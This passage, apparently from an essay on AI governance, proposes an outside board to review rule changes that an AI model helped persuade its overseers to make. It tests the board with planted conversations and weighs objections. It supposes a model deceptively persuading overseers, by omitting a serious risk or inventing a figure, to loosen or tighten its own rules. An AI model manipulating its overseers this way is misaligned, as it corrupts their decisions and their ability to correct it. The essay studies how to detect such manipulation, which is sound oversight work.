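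A fund also wouldn't stop reviewers from thinking alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many AI evaluators share friends, professional networks and "schools of thought" with staff at the companies they assess. This is another reason to have the nurse and the carer on the board.

### Testing the board with planted cases

Planted cases, like GAO's fake device, could also show whether a board notices bad arguments. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea from forensic laboratories and suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, so the evaluators don't know which ones are tests.

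To test whether a board can detect deceptive persuasion, testers should take one proposed change and prepare two versions of the conversation behind it, one in which the model gives an honest account and one in which it omits a serious risk or invents a figure. Different reviewers would see each version, and the testers would compare how often each group objected to the way the team had decided. Some of the proposed changes should be good ones, to check that reviewers notice deception even when they agree with the conclusion.

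If reviewers objected to 16 of 20 doctored conversations and five of 20 honest ones, the difference would be 55 percentage points. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be from about 29 to 81 points. Even a 29-point difference would show that the reviewers could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. If they objected to 16 of each, the company would know that its board was suspicious of most conversations, whether doctored or honest.

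But 40 tests is twice the 20 serious changes the board handles in a year. Several companies could share test cases and reviewers to spread the work, or one company could build up results over a few years. Someone outside the board would also have to make sure that no planted change reached a real user.

### Objections to such a board

The most obvious objection is that the board may block a morally right change. Annual reconsideration and appeals would correct some of these mistakes sooner but would not prevent them.

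Approving a narrower change could reduce the harm, though some patients would still be in pain because of the board. In the warden experiment, people who had been warned about a coding assistant often offered it a few files instead of refusing it outright or sharing the whole folder. Similarly, the board could let the model read back the dose printed on a patient's own prescription while waiting for evidence about anything riskier.

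Another objection is that such boards would make AI systems steadily more restrictive. A company will be tempted to review only the changes that loosen a rule, since those seem dangerous. But a model could also persuade its overseers to tighten a rule, perhaps by convincing them that it should never talk to relatives about dying. Suppose overseers accept 20 loosenings and 20 tightenings, half of each are mistaken, and the board reviews only the loosenings. If it approves 30% of the mistaken loosenings, three of them will take effect, along with all ten mistaken tightenings.

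The model's involvement should therefore trigger a review, whether the change loosens or tightens a rule. Many changes would be hard to classify as one or the other. Lifting the dosage rule, for example, gives carers more freedom but exposes patients to more risk. There is still a case for letting urgent restrictions start immediately, much as researchers may change a study without approval to remove an immediate hazard. These restrictions could expire after 30 days unless the board confirmed them.

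Critics could also ask what right a few outsiders have to overrule a company on a moral question. Sahoo and colleagues would answer with public records, fixed terms, and binding votes for the communities most at risk. This is better than letting the company choose the whole board, but someone still has to choose the two community representatives, and they can't speak for every carer who uses a chatbot.

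The objection has less force if the board mainly judges how the team reached its decision. Reviewers can send a change back to a team for not asking a pharmacist, without claiming better moral judgement than the team. They do make that claim when they refuse a change the team has properly checked, so those refusals should be rare, and the board should publish them with its reasons.
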